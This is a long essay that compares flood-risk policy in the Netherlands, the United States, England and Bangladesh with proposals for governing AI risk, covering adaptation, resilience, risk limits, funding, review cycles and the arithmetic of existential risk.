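From the late nineteenth century until 1927, the Corps tried to contain the Mississippi with levees alone. Its engineers expected a confined river to scour its bed deeper, making room for floodwater, and they closed outlets that had let high water escape. The engineer Charles Ellet had warned in the 1850s that longer levees would raise flood levels, and had recommended outlets and reservoirs.

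In 1927 the levees broke in many places. The water covered some 70,000 square kilometres and drove more than half a million people from their homes. The Flood Control Act of 1928 kept the levees and paid for higher ones, and also added floodways, strips of land that the Corps may flood to relieve pressure on the levees elsewhere.

One of them, the Birds Point-New Madrid Floodway, covers about 530 square kilometres of Missouri farmland, roughly twenty times the area of the Noordwaard. The government had bought the right to flood most of it long in advance, and the Corps first used the floodway in 1937.

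In the spring of 2011, the flow below where the Ohio joins the Mississippi exceeded 65,000 cubic metres per second, four times the design discharge of the Rhine. St. Louis Public Radio's *Will record flood of '11 lead to changes in Mississippi River management* (2011) reports that Missouri's attorney general appealed to the Supreme Court to stop the Corps from opening the floodway. The court did not intervene. Late on 2 May, the Corps opened the floodway by blowing up a stretch of levee just downstream of Cairo, Illinois. The river near Cairo fell by almost 15 centimetres in the first hour, according to the US Geological Survey's *New Madrid Floodway before and after breach*. Downstream, near Hickman, Kentucky, the opening lowered the forecast peak by 1.2 metres, according to Defense Media Network.

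About 50 families lived in the floodway. The water destroyed the village of Pinhook, and much of the land was still under water six weeks later. Farmers sued the federal government for compensation.

The Corps claims that the opening prevented more than $112 billion in damage, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Flood of 2011 anniversary*. This figure is doubtful because it is almost half of the $234 billion that a later Corps study attributed to all the levees and floodwalls in the system together, as reported in KRCU Public Radio's *More Than $2.8B In Damages From 2011 Flood* (2013). The true saving depends on which levees would have failed if the Corps had waited, which nobody can observe.

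The decision was probably right even if the saving the Corps claims is far too high. At an assumed $5,000 an acre, all 130,000 acres of the floodway were worth $650 million. One hundredth of the claimed saving would have covered the value of the land, with more than $450 million left for houses and repairs.

In its information paper *Birds Point-New Madrid Floodway* (2011), the Corps also credits the whole Mississippi project with preventing $370.3 billion in damage for $13.6 billion spent, a return of 27 to 1. The levee effect inflates this ratio, because the prevented damage includes damage to property that people built only because the levees existed.

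The Americans kept their levees alongside the floodways. In 2011 the Corps opened three floodways in one flood for the first time, and nearly all the levee and floodwall systems still suffered some damage, according to MPR News' *$2.8B damages in 2011 Mississippi River flood* (2013). But the Americans had settled in advance what the Dutch could not agree on in 2005. They had a law, a designated area with few residents and, for most of the land, a right to flood it that the government had already paid for. The state still fought the opening in court until the last moment.

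### The Galloway report and its 97 recommendations

In 1993 a flood on the upper Mississippi and the Missouri caused about $21 billion in damage. The White House asked the Interagency Floodplain Management Review Committee, led by Army brigadier general Gerald Galloway, to review federal policy. *Sharing the Challenge* (1994), the committee's report, made 97 recommendations, including that states and towns take more responsibility for what is built in floodplains and that cities prepare for a flood much larger than one with a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any year.

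After another Midwest flood caused more than $15 billion in damage in 2008, Senator Barbara Boxer asked the Corps what had happened to the recommendations. Deegan's *Using Causal Maps to Analyze Policy Complexity and Intergovernmental Coordination* sets out the Corps's 2009 answer.

| Progress by 2009 | Recommendations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 11 | Longer waiting period for flood insurance, better forecasting, shared data |
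| Partial | 65 | Flood maps, stricter flood standard for cities, buying critical land |
| None | 20 | National floodplain law, a commission for the upper Mississippi, Corps coordination of all levees |
| No longer relevant | 1 | |

The Corps used the "partial" rating generously. It gave no exact criteria, and it was rating some of its own work. For example, it counted the stricter standard for cities as partial progress because engineers had sometimes planned for a larger flood, although the 1-in-100 flood remained the norm.

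Deegan, who works for the Corps, found that proposals for research made good progress, while those that gave new powers to the federal government or mentioned the environment mostly did not. Newspapers had presented the report as a plan for "greening" the floodplains, which reduced its support in Congress. In the Netherlands, by contrast, new natural areas increased support for the river-widening programme, probably because the programme paid for them and towns benefited from them.

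The American case is also a reason not to rely on disasters to change policy. When the 1993 flood came, federal planners had nearly finished an updated national programme for floodplains. Yet about six months after the Galloway report, Plasencia wrote in *Sharing the Challenge: Future Impacts and Next Steps* that national flood policy had evolved in response to major floods but rarely on its merits, and that some people already doubted whether much would change.

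The government did buy out thousands of flooded homes. The town of Valmeyer, Illinois, moved to a bluff above the river.

### When insurance encourages exposure

The US federal government began selling flood insurance in 1968 because private insurers had largely withdrawn. Communities can join the programme only if they regulate building in the floodplain. The insurance helps people recover, but if it costs too little, it can also encourage them to live in dangerous places.

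Suppose a house has a 1 in 50 chance each year of a flood that does $100,000 in damage, so the expected loss is $2,000 a year. If the owner pays a premium of $800, other people cover the remaining $1,200. At an interest rate of 4%, that subsidy is worth $30,000 if it lasts indefinitely, and a buyer who expects it to last can pay that much more for the house. Ending the subsidy would cost the current owner the same $30,000, which helps explain why Congress has struggled to charge the full price. In 2017 Congress cancelled $16 billion of the programme's debt to the treasury.

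Levee rules add to the problem. Federal law does not require owners of mortgaged houses to buy flood insurance if the houses are behind a levee that can withstand the 1-in-100 flood. However, a larger flood is still more likely than not over a lifetime, and many of the people it reached would be uninsured.

It is not clear that the programme has increased building in floodplains overall. Its land-use rules discourage such building and may explain the slowdown in building behind levees that Ding and colleagues measured. Later reforms have also reduced the incentive to build in floodplains. In 1994 Congress lengthened the waiting period from 5 to 30 days, so that people could no longer put off buying cover until the river was rising. In October 2021 the programme began to base premiums on the risk to each property, but the law limits most increases to 18% a year.

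### Making Space for Water

England's flood strategy of 2004 was mainly about dealing with all kinds of flooding together, including flooding from blocked drains and groundwater, although its name, *Making space for water*, suggests a copy of Room for the River. Until then, policy had concentrated on defences against rivers and the sea. The environment ministry, Defra, proposed the change after serious floods in 2000 and a government study of future flooding. Its consultation paper says the name expresses a wish to manage the harm that floods do to people and the economy. Ministers confirmed the approach for the next twenty years in Defra's *First Government Response* (2005).

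Defences remained central. A Defra leaflet describes the new strategy alongside a target to improve protection for at least 100,000 households between 2005 and 2008.

In the summer of 2007, heavy rain in Britain overwhelmed drains and small rivers and flooded tens of thousands of homes. The government admitted that surface water might be a bigger problem than previously thought, according to the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Fifth Report*. The committee of MPs also criticised the government's strategy because it treated floods separately from other water issues, such as reuse. In its reply, published in the committee's *First Special Report*, the government pointed out that its review of flooding from all sources was already under way. A 2010 law then made local councils responsible for managing local flood risk. The 2007 floods seem to have led the government to write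 into law a direction that ministers had already chosen.

The strategy's results are difficult to measure. A later evaluation, *Analysing and evaluating flood risk governance in England* (2016), cites an official estimate that one in six properties is at risk. That estimate ignores existing defences, so it would be the same even if the government had doubled their strength.

### London's thresholds and deadlines

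The North Sea flood of 1953 also led to the Thames Barrier, which has protected London from storm surges since 1982. Between 2002 and 2009, the Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, worked out how to protect the city for the rest of the century. Its plan, Thames Estuary 2100, was an early use of adaptation pathways, a method the agency developed partly with Dutch partners.

The fact sheet *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives the plan's three thresholds. Two are water levels with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring each year, measured in metres above the national reference level. When that level exceeds 5.24 metres at Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, higher defences downstream of the barrier must be ready. When it exceeds 6.5 metres at the barrier itself, London needs an improved barrier or a new one. The third threshold is an average of 50 barrier closures a year. Beyond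 that, the operators would not have enough time for maintenance, so the walls upstream must be high enough for the barrier to stay open during more high tides.

Reeder and Ranger's *How do you adapt in an uncertain world?* describes how the planners chose the range of futures to prepare for. They first assumed that extreme water levels might rise by up to 4.2 metres by 2100. Later research reduced the worst case to 2.7 metres and put the most likely rise at 0.9 metres. The advice for the near future stayed the same, which suggests that the method can still work after a large revision of the science. An improved barrier would be enough for a rise of about 2.3 metres. If the mean sea level rose by 5 metres, London could hardly survive in its present form.

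The Environment Agency published the first full revision of Thames Estuary 2100 in 2023. The dates below come from the agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*.

| Step | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise the defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose the future barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
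| Have it in operation | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency also reopened the choice between barriers. It had favoured two options, but a new comparison found that the options were much closer in costs and benefits, so the agency kept them all. One is to store tidal water on four marshes, an idea the original planners had rejected.

Even these dates may be too late. In August 2026 senior officials told the *Financial Times* that London might need a replacement barrier between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20 billion. Rosanes, summarising the report in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, adds that construction could take up to 30 years. If both estimates are right, the decision is due between 2020 and 2030, at least ten years before the plan's date of 2040. The published plan still gives 2070 for the replacement, and the earlier dates rest on what unnamed officials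 told the newspaper.

They gave wear as the reason. The operators have used the gates more often than the designers expected, which has damaged the structure faster. They closed the gates 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, compared with about four times a year in the rest of the barrier's history. Monitoring only the sea level would not have revealed this wear. The limit on closures does cover heavy use, but it applies to a long-term average, which one exceptional winter barely changes even though the extra closures wear out the gates.

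To preserve the Thames Barrier, the Environment Agency will stop closing it for smaller river floods, which will increase the risk of flooding in parts of west London. According to its *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the agency also accepts more frequent flooding on the marshes of the outer estuary, where there is too little property to justify higher defences. The rest of the estuary will get higher walls, and by 2120 it will need a barrier with locks and a second set of gates.

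### The dispute over the Flood Action Plan

About a fifth of Bangladesh floods in an ordinary monsoon. Bengali has one word, *barsha*, for the yearly high water that farmers and fishermen depend on, and another, *bonna*, for a destructive flood. In 1988, a year after another severe flood, floodwater covered about 60% of the country.

Foreign governments quickly paid for studies, which reached different conclusions. French engineers proposed high embankments along the main rivers for roughly $5 to $10 billion, when Bangladesh's economy produced about $30 billion a year. An American team doubted that engineers could control such rivers and recommended living with the floods while improving forecasts and protecting the most important places. The World Bank coordinated a compromise, the Flood Action Plan, which began in 1990 with 26 studies and pilot projects.

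Supporters of embankments argued that a poor and crowded country could not develop while floods kept destroying its crops, and that protected farmers could grow more productive rice. Opponents answered that embankments would keep fish out of the fields and trap rainwater behind them. The embankments would also need constant rebuilding, because the Jamuna can wear away hundreds of metres of its bank in a year. In 1988 the river's flow reached nearly 100,000 cubic metres per second, about six times the Rhine's design discharge. Many critics also objected that planners had hardly consulted the people who would lose their land.

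At Tangail, north-west of Dhaka, engineers on a project with Dutch and German funding divided the land into compartments with gates, so that people could let in the useful yearly flood and keep out an extreme one. The gates had to serve both fishermen and farmers with fields at different heights, who needed the water at different times.

The plan ended in the mid-1990s without the continuous embankments that the French engineers had proposed. Barriers had gained powerful supporters after the 1988 flood, but the cost, the shifting rivers and local opposition stopped the largest scheme. Bangladesh kept its older embankments, including the one along the Jamuna that Ferdous and colleagues later studied.

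### Why cyclones kill far fewer people

On the coast, a cyclone can drive several metres of seawater over the land within hours, and this flooding does not benefit crops. The cyclone of 1970 killed between 300,000 and 500,000 people, the cyclone of 1991 killed about 138,000, and Cyclone Sidr killed roughly 3,400 to 4,200 in 2007. Cyclone Amphan killed a few dozen people in Bangladesh in 2020.

After 1970 the government and the Red Cross set up a network of volunteers who carry warnings from village to village. Shelter building sped up after 1991. *Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* (Haque et al., 2012) attributes the fall in cyclone deaths to these measures, along with evacuation plans, public awareness, coastal embankments and replanted forests.

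A survey after the 1991 cyclone suggests how well shelters can protect people. *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991* (Bern et al., 1993) reports that nearly 22% of the people who did not reach a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who reached one survived. The sample was not random, but the difference is very large.

Deaths fell by a factor of about 33 between 1991 and 2007. If the two storms had been equally dangerous and shelter had been the only difference, about 97% of the people in danger would have had to find shelter in 2007, even if nobody had in 1991. Shelters probably explain only part of the fall, because many people who heard the warning before Sidr stayed at home. If half of those in danger reached safety, shelter would have halved the deaths, leaving a factor of about 16 to explain.

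Some of the decline was luck. Cyclone Sidr came ashore near the Sundarbans, a large and thinly populated mangrove forest, and missed high tide. But later storms have also killed far fewer people than the earlier ones did, and several lucky storms in a row are much less likely than one. The people who evacuated may also have come mostly from the lowest land, where staying was most dangerous. Warnings and shelters therefore probably account for a large share of the decline, though the figures are too rough to estimate how large.

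### Where the Dutch pattern holds

Floods often speed up plans that already exist, as they did in the Netherlands in 1953 and in England in 2007. Ellet's idea of outlets was adopted only after the flood of 1927, some seventy years after he proposed it. The Galloway report is the clearest exception. It offered a detailed plan after a costly flood, but that was not enough, because its main proposals needed Congress to change who controls land and levees, and too few of the people involved stood to gain. Planning can also begin without a new flood, as it did with London's plan for the century and the Dutch Veerman committee.

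None of the three countries gave up its main barriers. The places that did without them, or accepted weaker ones, mostly had few people per kilometre of wall, as the old Noordwaard did. On the outer Thames marshes and in Valmeyer, accepting floods or moving away was cheaper than protection. In central London, protection is cheaper. According to the Environment Agency's *Funding Thames Estuary 2100*, the whole estuary plan would cost £16.2 billion up to 2100 and benefits 1.42 million people. That is about £150 per person a year.

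The cost of a barrier compared with the harm it prevents explains countries' choices between building barriers and limiting damage better than their wealth does. Bangladesh could not have walled off its coast against the largest surges, which fits the expectation that limiting damage achieves most where barriers are unaffordable. But it also built many kilometres of lower coastal embankments, which keep out ordinary tides and salt water. Wealthy England relies on councils and householders to limit the damage from cloudbursts, because no wall can keep out rain.

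Belief in a permanent hazard explains these policies less well. Bangladeshi farmers had lived with yearly floods for centuries, yet their government seriously considered embankments along every major river once foreign donors offered to help. London's planners expect the sea to go on rising after 2100, and they may eventually close the Thames to the tide altogether.

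## What AI policy has taken from the management of natural hazards

In all four countries, governments turned to limiting flood damage mainly where barriers cost too much or could not work. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) makes much the same argument about AI, on the grounds that controlling which systems exist, and who can use them, gets harder as they get cheaper to build. Training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020. Two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024 researchers estimated that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than was used for GPT-3.

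Bernardi and colleagues base their case on the rising cost of control, which also explains much of the Dutch turn away from raising dikes. They don't claim that the danger will last forever. Their historical examples, pedestrian accidents and smoking in Britain, are dangers that rose and then fell as people adjusted.

### An idea from climate policy

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability once it has spread to a given extent. They trace the chain of events from a system's development to its final effects, and sort measures by the step at which each one acts. Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into giving up access to company files. The flood column below is an addition to their scheme.

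| Step in the chain | Type of measure | Example | Nearest flood counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development and spread | Changing the system or who gets it | Train the model to refuse, or restrict access | Less high water, for instance through storage upstream |
| Harmful use | Avoidance | Make employees' contact details hard to find | None, since nobody can deter a river |
| First harm | Defence | Train employees to recognise the emails | Dikes and river widening |
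| Further effects | Remedy | Plant false documents among the real ones | Shelters, evacuation and rebuilding |

Bernardi and colleagues borrowed the distinction from climate policy, where cutting emissions tackles the source and adaptation deals with the climate change that still happens. A dike is adaptation in this sense, and *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a blog post by one of the paper's authors, gives flood defences as an example.

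The Dutch debate over dikes and damage limitation is almost entirely about what Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation. Making an AI model safer is like making a river calmer, which Dutch engineers have never been able to do. The Dutch record therefore gives no reason to spend less on making models safe.

Bernardi and colleagues also describe a three-step cycle in which a society identifies and assesses risks, chooses responses, then carries them out and measures whether they work. They call a society resilient if it does this well. Climate planners use similar cycles, and the Delta Programme runs one by law. Bernardi and colleagues expect the cycle to be harder to run for AI, because the technology changes fast and AI systems can cause harm very indirectly.

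### Measuring preparedness, and expecting accidents

The cycle needs a way to measure how well prepared a country is. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes indicators for this, adapted from general research on disasters and resilience. They measure vulnerability, including background conditions such as public health. They also measure the capacity to cope with a shock, for example with stocks of medicine, and to adapt over the longer term.

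A trial on Australia found room for improvement in medical stockpiles and in checks on purchases of dangerous chemical and biological materials. But it could not establish whether the country was prepared enough, because there was no agreed target and no comparable score for other countries. Dutch water authorities, by contrast, can tell whether a dike is strong enough because the law sets a numerical standard.

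Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give resilience a larger role in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, and recommend resilience as "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks." They contrast it with nonproliferation, which means limiting who has powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on models that anyone can download. They take their definition of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, who compared ways of governing new technologies.

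Others assume that accidents will happen. *Disaster Preparedness for AI Safety* (Maharaj, 2025), a talk by a safety researcher with a background in ecology, calls for warning systems, drills, quarantine rules and people who can take over when an AI system fails. Maharaj thought in 2016 that every AI disaster might be avoidable, but now considers that naive. After seeing how the world responded to climate disasters, Maharaj also doubts that an AI disaster would make people take the risks seriously. The fate of the Galloway report partly supports that doubt.

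*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper by Jackson (2026) for the research institute RAND, builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems sooner or later combine in ways nobody foresaw. Jackson expects such "normal AI accidents" to become a lasting part of life. His models are fire protection, Cold War civil defence and American preparations for terrorism after 2001.

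Jackson adds an economic argument that the other proposals lack. In his example, a country that obtains advanced AI late, but suffers 5% less damage from accidents, eventually overtakes the country that had it first. How soon depends on the size of the damage. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose AI earns each country $100 billion a year and accidents cost the leader $95 billion a year. A rival that starts five years later, with 5% less damage, catches up about ten years after the leader began. If accidents cost the leader only $20 billion a year, catching up takes about 400 years. So the argument is strong only if accidents cancel out most of what AI earns.

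Other papers borrow the practice of revising policy as knowledge grows. *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance (2024)* traces this practice to ecosystem management, and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance (2025)* refers policymakers to climate and environmental policy. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, wants governments to plan for several possible futures up to 2030 instead of relying on fixed compliance rules.

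None of these proposals takes Dutch flood policy as its model. They draw on climate adaptation, ecology and disaster management in general, and mention floods at most as an example. The comparison is not obvious even in the Dutch parliament. Dassen writes in his 2026 member's policy paper, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Dassen over kunstmatige intelligentie*, that AI is washing over the country like a tsunami, but he asks for a ban on AI that threatens human dignity too much and for a treaty modelled on the one for nuclear weapons. The comparison of institutions that follows is therefore new and untested in practice.

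### Limits on tolerated risk

AI law has no figure like the Dutch limit of 1 in 100,000 on a person's yearly chance of dying in a flood. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but it sets no maximum probability for them. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk by the harm that a single incident could do, such as more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set a maximum probability either.

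The closest thing to a limit is in developers' safety frameworks, voluntary policies that require extra safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability. Gandhi and colleagues point out that capability tests predict risk poorly, since the harm also depends on how people use the model and how well prepared they are. A capability threshold resembles the old Dutch design discharge in that both are easier to measure than the risk itself. The Dutch example is a warning, because many river dikes turned out to be far more likely to fail than their standard suggested.

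*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) places the decision on acceptable risk at the planning stage, before anyone analyses a particular danger. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody can give a meaningful probability for an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate it from.

Showing with 95% confidence that the yearly probability of a disaster is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 years without one, so waiting for a track record is impractical. Dutch engineers instead calculate the probability from things they can measure, such as water levels and soil properties. Until AI developers have comparable measurements, a legal limit on probability will work better for frequent, smaller failures than for rare catastrophes.

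### Money and an independent voice

A protected fund would be much easier to copy, because it can pay for useful work before anyone knows the probabilities. The reason for having one also applies to AI. PBL observed that political interest in flood protection tends to decline rapidly after a disaster, and there is no obvious reason to expect interest to last longer after an AI accident.

Bernardi and colleagues ask governments, philanthropists and companies to pay for adaptation. The EU AI Act and the American state laws mainly impose duties on companies and create no long-term budget for defences elsewhere in society. Dassen proposes a tax on companies that replace workers with AI, but it would pay for retraining. A fund for AI risks could start with medical stockpiles and the security of power and water networks. Jackson notes that better defences against disease would help against natural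 outbreaks even if nobody ever used AI to cause an outbreak.

The Delta Commissioner advocates for the Dutch fund. One edition of the Deltaprogramma ends its chapter on the fund with his conclusion on whether the financing is secure. The EU's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, is part of the European Commission. A panel of independent scientists can warn the Office about a dangerous model, but it doesn't draw up a national programme or judge whether governments are spending enough.

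The United States has a weaker arrangement. In September 2026 the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Associated Press reported that President Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary, so the overseer cannot use it to make companies keep their promises. An auditor also looks at one company at a time, whereas the Delta Commissioner must assess whether the combined work of hundreds of public bodies keeps the country safe.

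### Reviews and signals

AI policy has adopted regular review more fully than any other part of the Dutch system, though it did not take the idea from the Dutch. The American standards institute NIST called its AI risk framework a "living document" when it published version 1.0 in 2023. As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to review the Act's lists of banned and high-risk uses every year. The Commission must also evaluate the whole law by August 2029 and every four years after that.

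European legislators have since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, which Dassen criticises as weakening the law. The first full evaluation can therefore draw on at most twenty months of experience with those duties.

A fixed review schedule may also be too slow for AI. Six years between reviews suits a sea that rises by millimetres a year, but a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025), points out that a new model arrives every few months and can make earlier risk estimates obsolete. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends that lawmakers design AI policy from the start so that measures can be revised or withdrawn. It also warns that early measures can set a course that is hard to correct with later rules, much as houses built in a floodplain limit what engineers can do there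 later.

Signals agreed in advance would allow action between reviews. The capability thresholds in developers' frameworks are signals of this kind, like the water levels in London's plan for the Thames. But a company that sets its own threshold can also change the action it triggers. In February 2026 Anthropic, a leading developer, dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

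These thresholds also commit only the company to act. No government has promised to enlarge its medical stocks or repair its water companies' software when a model crosses a threshold. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. This is useful, but the reports come after something has gone wrong.

Public defences need an earlier signal because they take time to build, as a successor to the Maeslant barrier would. Suppose a dangerous AI capability doubles every six months and the defence against it takes two years to prepare. Work would have to begin when the capability is at one-sixteenth of the critical level, when many people would find the danger hard to take seriously. These figures are invented, but any capability that grows by doubling creates the same difficulty.

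### Outer layers and growing dependence

Most AI rules in force in 2026 concern developers and so correspond to the first layer of the Dutch scheme. Once its postponed duties apply, the EU AI Act will also require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep people in charge of them. Jackson describes further layers, in which power companies and hospitals would keep the ability to work without AI. Local emergency services would find out beforehand whether they are allowed to disconnect a data centre, and its operators would need a way to isolate one customer's system without shutting down the rest.

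Hardly anyone has a legal duty to do these things, and the Dutch experience suggests that naming the layers will not be enough. Three-layer flood protection had been official policy since 2009, but the Netherlands Court of Audit still found slow progress behind the dikes (*Minister of I&W must look beyond 2050*, 2023). It noted that other countries were making themselves safer through spatial planning, so progress was possible.

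No AI arrangement deals properly with the equivalent of the levee effect, in which people come to rely on a system because it works well most of the time, so a rare failure affects many more of them. Maharaj argues that an off switch is of little use if so many people depend on the system that nobody dares to press it, and therefore wants human backups in place first. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar problem in nonproliferation. If everyone relies on a few well-guarded models, one flaw can expose all the services built on them, and governments may neglect the defences they would need if a model leaked.

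The EU AI Act touches on this, because the European Commission can consider how many business users a model has when it decides whether the stricter duties apply. That number measures how far a model has spread, but not whether its users could manage without it. Gandhi and colleagues include a country's reliance on digital services among their possible indicators, which would be a start. The AI levee effect is plausible, but so far researchers have nothing like the settlement data that they have for American floodplains.

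### Whether resilience makes avoidable danger seem normal

Talk of resilience worries people who think much of the danger from AI is avoidable. If officials describe AI accidents as something to live with, like high water, the public may stop asking why companies release dangerous systems at all. Taxpayers would pay for protection while developers kept the profits. Officials would also have an excuse to delay stricter rules, just as some critics of the Delta Programme suspect that "adaptive" has become an excuse for waiting.

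Defenders reply that prevention will sometimes fail regardless of the law. Bernardi and colleagues mention that Llama leaked online a week after Meta made the model available to researchers on request. Small teams can also strip the safeguards from a downloaded model at little cost. Jackson writes that his paper argues against relying on prevention alone, not against prevention itself.

This answers the worry fairly well for Bernardi and colleagues and for Jackson, who want both, but less well for Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that most nonproliferation measures make the risks worse in the long run. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that some measures they favour, such as releasing open models, might make a superintelligent system harder to control. They advise governments to pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people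 have already downloaded, so changing course might come too late.

The worry also has an economic version, which an invented example can test. Suppose an AI system has a 1% chance each year of causing $1 billion in damage. A safeguard that costs the developer $2 million a year would halve that chance, reducing the expected damage by $5 million a year. If the developer has to pay for 60% of any damage, the safeguard saves it an expected $3 million a year, which is more than the safeguard costs, so the developer installs it.

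Now suppose the government's preparations halve the damage an accident would do. The safeguard then saves the developer only $1.5 million a year, less than the $2 million it costs, so the developer drops it. Society would still have been better off with the safeguard, because it prevents $2.5 million in expected damage.

Preparation can therefore weaken prevention, but in this example it is still worthwhile if it costs less than $2 million a year. Before the government prepares, the expected damage and the safeguard together cost $7 million a year. Afterwards, the developer drops the safeguard and the expected damage is $5 million a year. If the developer kept the safeguard, the total would be $4.5 million. Making the developer pay for all the damage would give it reason to do so, which would save society the extra $500,000 a year. This works only for damage that a company can pay for and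 a society can recover from.

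## Where the comparison with AI risk fails

The most serious of six differences between the two hazards is that some of the losses people fear from AI would leave nobody to learn from them. The Dutch could learn from the flood of 1953 because most of the country survived it, and within about a year a committee had decided what to build.

### Losses without recovery

A terminal loss, such as human extinction, allows no recovery and no later learning. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, separates terminal from recoverable losses by adding one term to a standard economic formula. The formula adds up well-being over all future years, giving distant years less weight. Leigh multiplies each year by S, which is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A flood or a war lowers well-being for some years but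 leaves S at 1, while extinction sets it to 0 permanently. Van Dantzig did not need this term in his model because he assumed that people repair the polder after every flood.

Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening in any year. If it is a flood, a town can expect about one a century and can compare the cost of repairs with the cost of a higher dike. If recovery is impossible, the chance of getting through the century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

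| Yearly chance of a terminal loss | Survival over 100 years | Over 500 years | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.7% | 0 |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 61% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every 50 years | 47% | 37% | 37% |
| 1%, halving every 10 years | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 1%, halving every 10 years until it reaches 0.1% | 78% | 52% | 0 |

The halving here happens in steps. If the risk fell a little every year instead, the 82% would be about 86%.

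When the yearly chance of catastrophe is small, the probability of survival is close to e^(−H), where H is the sum of those yearly chances. Lasting survival is possible only if H stays finite, so the yearly chance has to keep falling fast enough for the sum to converge. Keeping the chance low but constant, which is a respectable goal for a dike, would only postpone a terminal catastrophe.

The philosopher Toby Ord builds on this arithmetic in *The Precipice* (2020), the main passages of which are collected in the Effective Altruism Forum post *what is existential security*. He defines an existential risk as one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, through extinction or an irreversible collapse or dystopia. At a constant risk of 1% a century, Ord writes, humanity would last another hundred centuries on average. If people cut the risk by a tenth each century, to 0.9% and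 then 0.81%, the chance of never suffering such a catastrophe would be just over 90%. He thinks this need not take ever greater effort, because good institutions also protect later centuries and the stock of dangerous new technologies may be limited.

The best reply to this objection is that good flood policy also makes the yearly probability fall. In the 50-year example based on CPB's model, the flood probability after each dike raising is almost two-thirds lower than after the previous one. The yearly probabilities add up to only about 1.5% over all future years, so people who followed the plan forever would probably never see a flood. But the plan starts at 1 in 6,800 a year, and the probability falls only because a richer country has more to lose and pays for higher dikes. Nothing guarantees that AI risk will fall in the same way. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a case in which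 an economy run by AI grows and nobody reduces the danger. The yearly chance of extinction rises slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of consumption, but extinction is still certain in the end.

Permanence also changes what protection is worth. In van Dantzig's formula, a longer-lasting danger justifies a higher dike. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, reaches almost the opposite result for extinction, because a high continuing risk lowers the value of the future being protected. In his simplest model, each century of human life is worth v and carries a risk r of extinction, so the expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r. The future is therefore worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20% a century, and almost a thousand if it is 0.1%.

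Suppose people cut the risk r in their own century by a fraction f. Their chance of survival rises by f·r. If each century is worth v, survival is worth v/r, counting the present century, so the reduction is worth f·v. That is at most the value of one century, however high the risk is, because later centuries remain as dangerous as before.

The result changes if the danger is temporary. Thorstad uses the term "time of perils hypothesis" for the view that risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity gets through this period. If the risk is 20% a century for two centuries and 0.1% after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth less than half a century. People who expect the acute risk from AI to be short-lived therefore have good reason to concentrate on getting through it. Those who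 expect a permanent danger should prefer measures that keep working, but these have to be powerful, because at 20% a century, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century is worth only about half a century.

Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague, and notes that settling other planets would mainly protect against natural disasters. He takes more seriously the economic argument that richer societies spend more on safety until the risk falls. But he objects that most of the danger comes from new technology, not from consumption as the underlying model assumes, and that countries underspend on protection that benefits everyone. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad 2023) defends his general argument again. But the 2022 paper sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under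 a single authority able to manage the other risks. His doubts therefore hardly apply to one of the main ways an acute period of AI risk might end.

The Dutch idea of layers carries over better than the Dutch cost-benefit analysis. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three steps. A catastrophe begins, it becomes global, and it then kills everyone or prevents recovery. The probability of extinction is the product of the chances at each step:

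p = c·g·e.

With invented values of 10%, 20% and 5%, p is 0.1%. Halving any one of these values also halves p, so money should go to whichever one it can reduce by the largest proportion, as in a flood budget.

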